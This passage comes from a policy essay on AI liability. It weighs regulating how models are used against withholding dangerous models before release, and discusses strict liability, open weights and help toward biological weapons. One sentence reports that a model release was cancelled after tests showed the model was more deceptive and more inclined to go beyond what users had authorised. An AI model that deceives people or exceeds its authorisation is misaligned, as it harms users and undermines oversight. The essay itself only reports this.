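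This approach has advantages. The hospital knows its patients and the tax firm knows its clients, while Larkfield knows neither. Laws on fraud and medical devices already exist, and a student who publishes a small model wouldn't need a lawyer. But the approach works least well for the largest harms, because a penalty is unlikely to deter someone prepared to kill thousands of people, and that person couldn't compensate the victims afterwards.

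Those on the other side answer that Larkfield can always decide whether to release a model, even if it may not be able to control the model afterwards, and that it should withhold any dangerous model it can't make safe enough. OpenAI accepts a version of this. Lehane writes that the company will slow or stop the deployment of systems it "cannot sufficiently safeguard", and OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised.

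American law on injuries offers some support. A company that uses explosives is generally liable for the damage however careful it was. Courts are more likely to treat an activity this way if reasonable care can't eliminate its risk, though they also weigh other factors. It is doubtful that courts would extend this rule to publishing a model, especially when a criminal does the actual damage. SB 1047 did not impose such strict liability. Amer and colleagues, whose theorem critics of safety rules might cite, write that using impossibility to shed responsibility is "a moral failure".

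Taken literally, though, a rule against releasing models their developers can't control would forbid every capable model, including hosted ones, because no developer can stop every jailbreak. The rule's supporters need to specify how much control is enough, for which harms and against whom. To do that, they must rely again on failure rates and safety cases, despite the gaps in both.

Ng's comparison is sound for a model that adds little to what a criminal could already do, since a motor is a small and easily replaced part of a bomb. But a model that supplied the scarce expertise for a biological weapon would be more like the explosive, and governments restrict who may buy explosives as well as punishing those who misuse them. Lawmakers could therefore apply the two positions to different harms. They could deal with phishing by regulating uses and catching criminals, while requiring a developer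 to show, before release, that its model wouldn't give much help to someone making a pathogen.

Open weights make that requirement harder to design. Lehane wants strict rules for the few laboratories with the most capable models, but doesn't want those rules to become "open-weights policy by another name". He points out that most open models compete on cost and control. His two aims are compatible for those models, but they conflict for an open model as capable as the best hosted ones, which Moonshot claims Kimi K3 nearly is. If Larkfield had released such a model, it could fairly say that it had no way to switch off the student's copy, but it could have chosen not to post the file.
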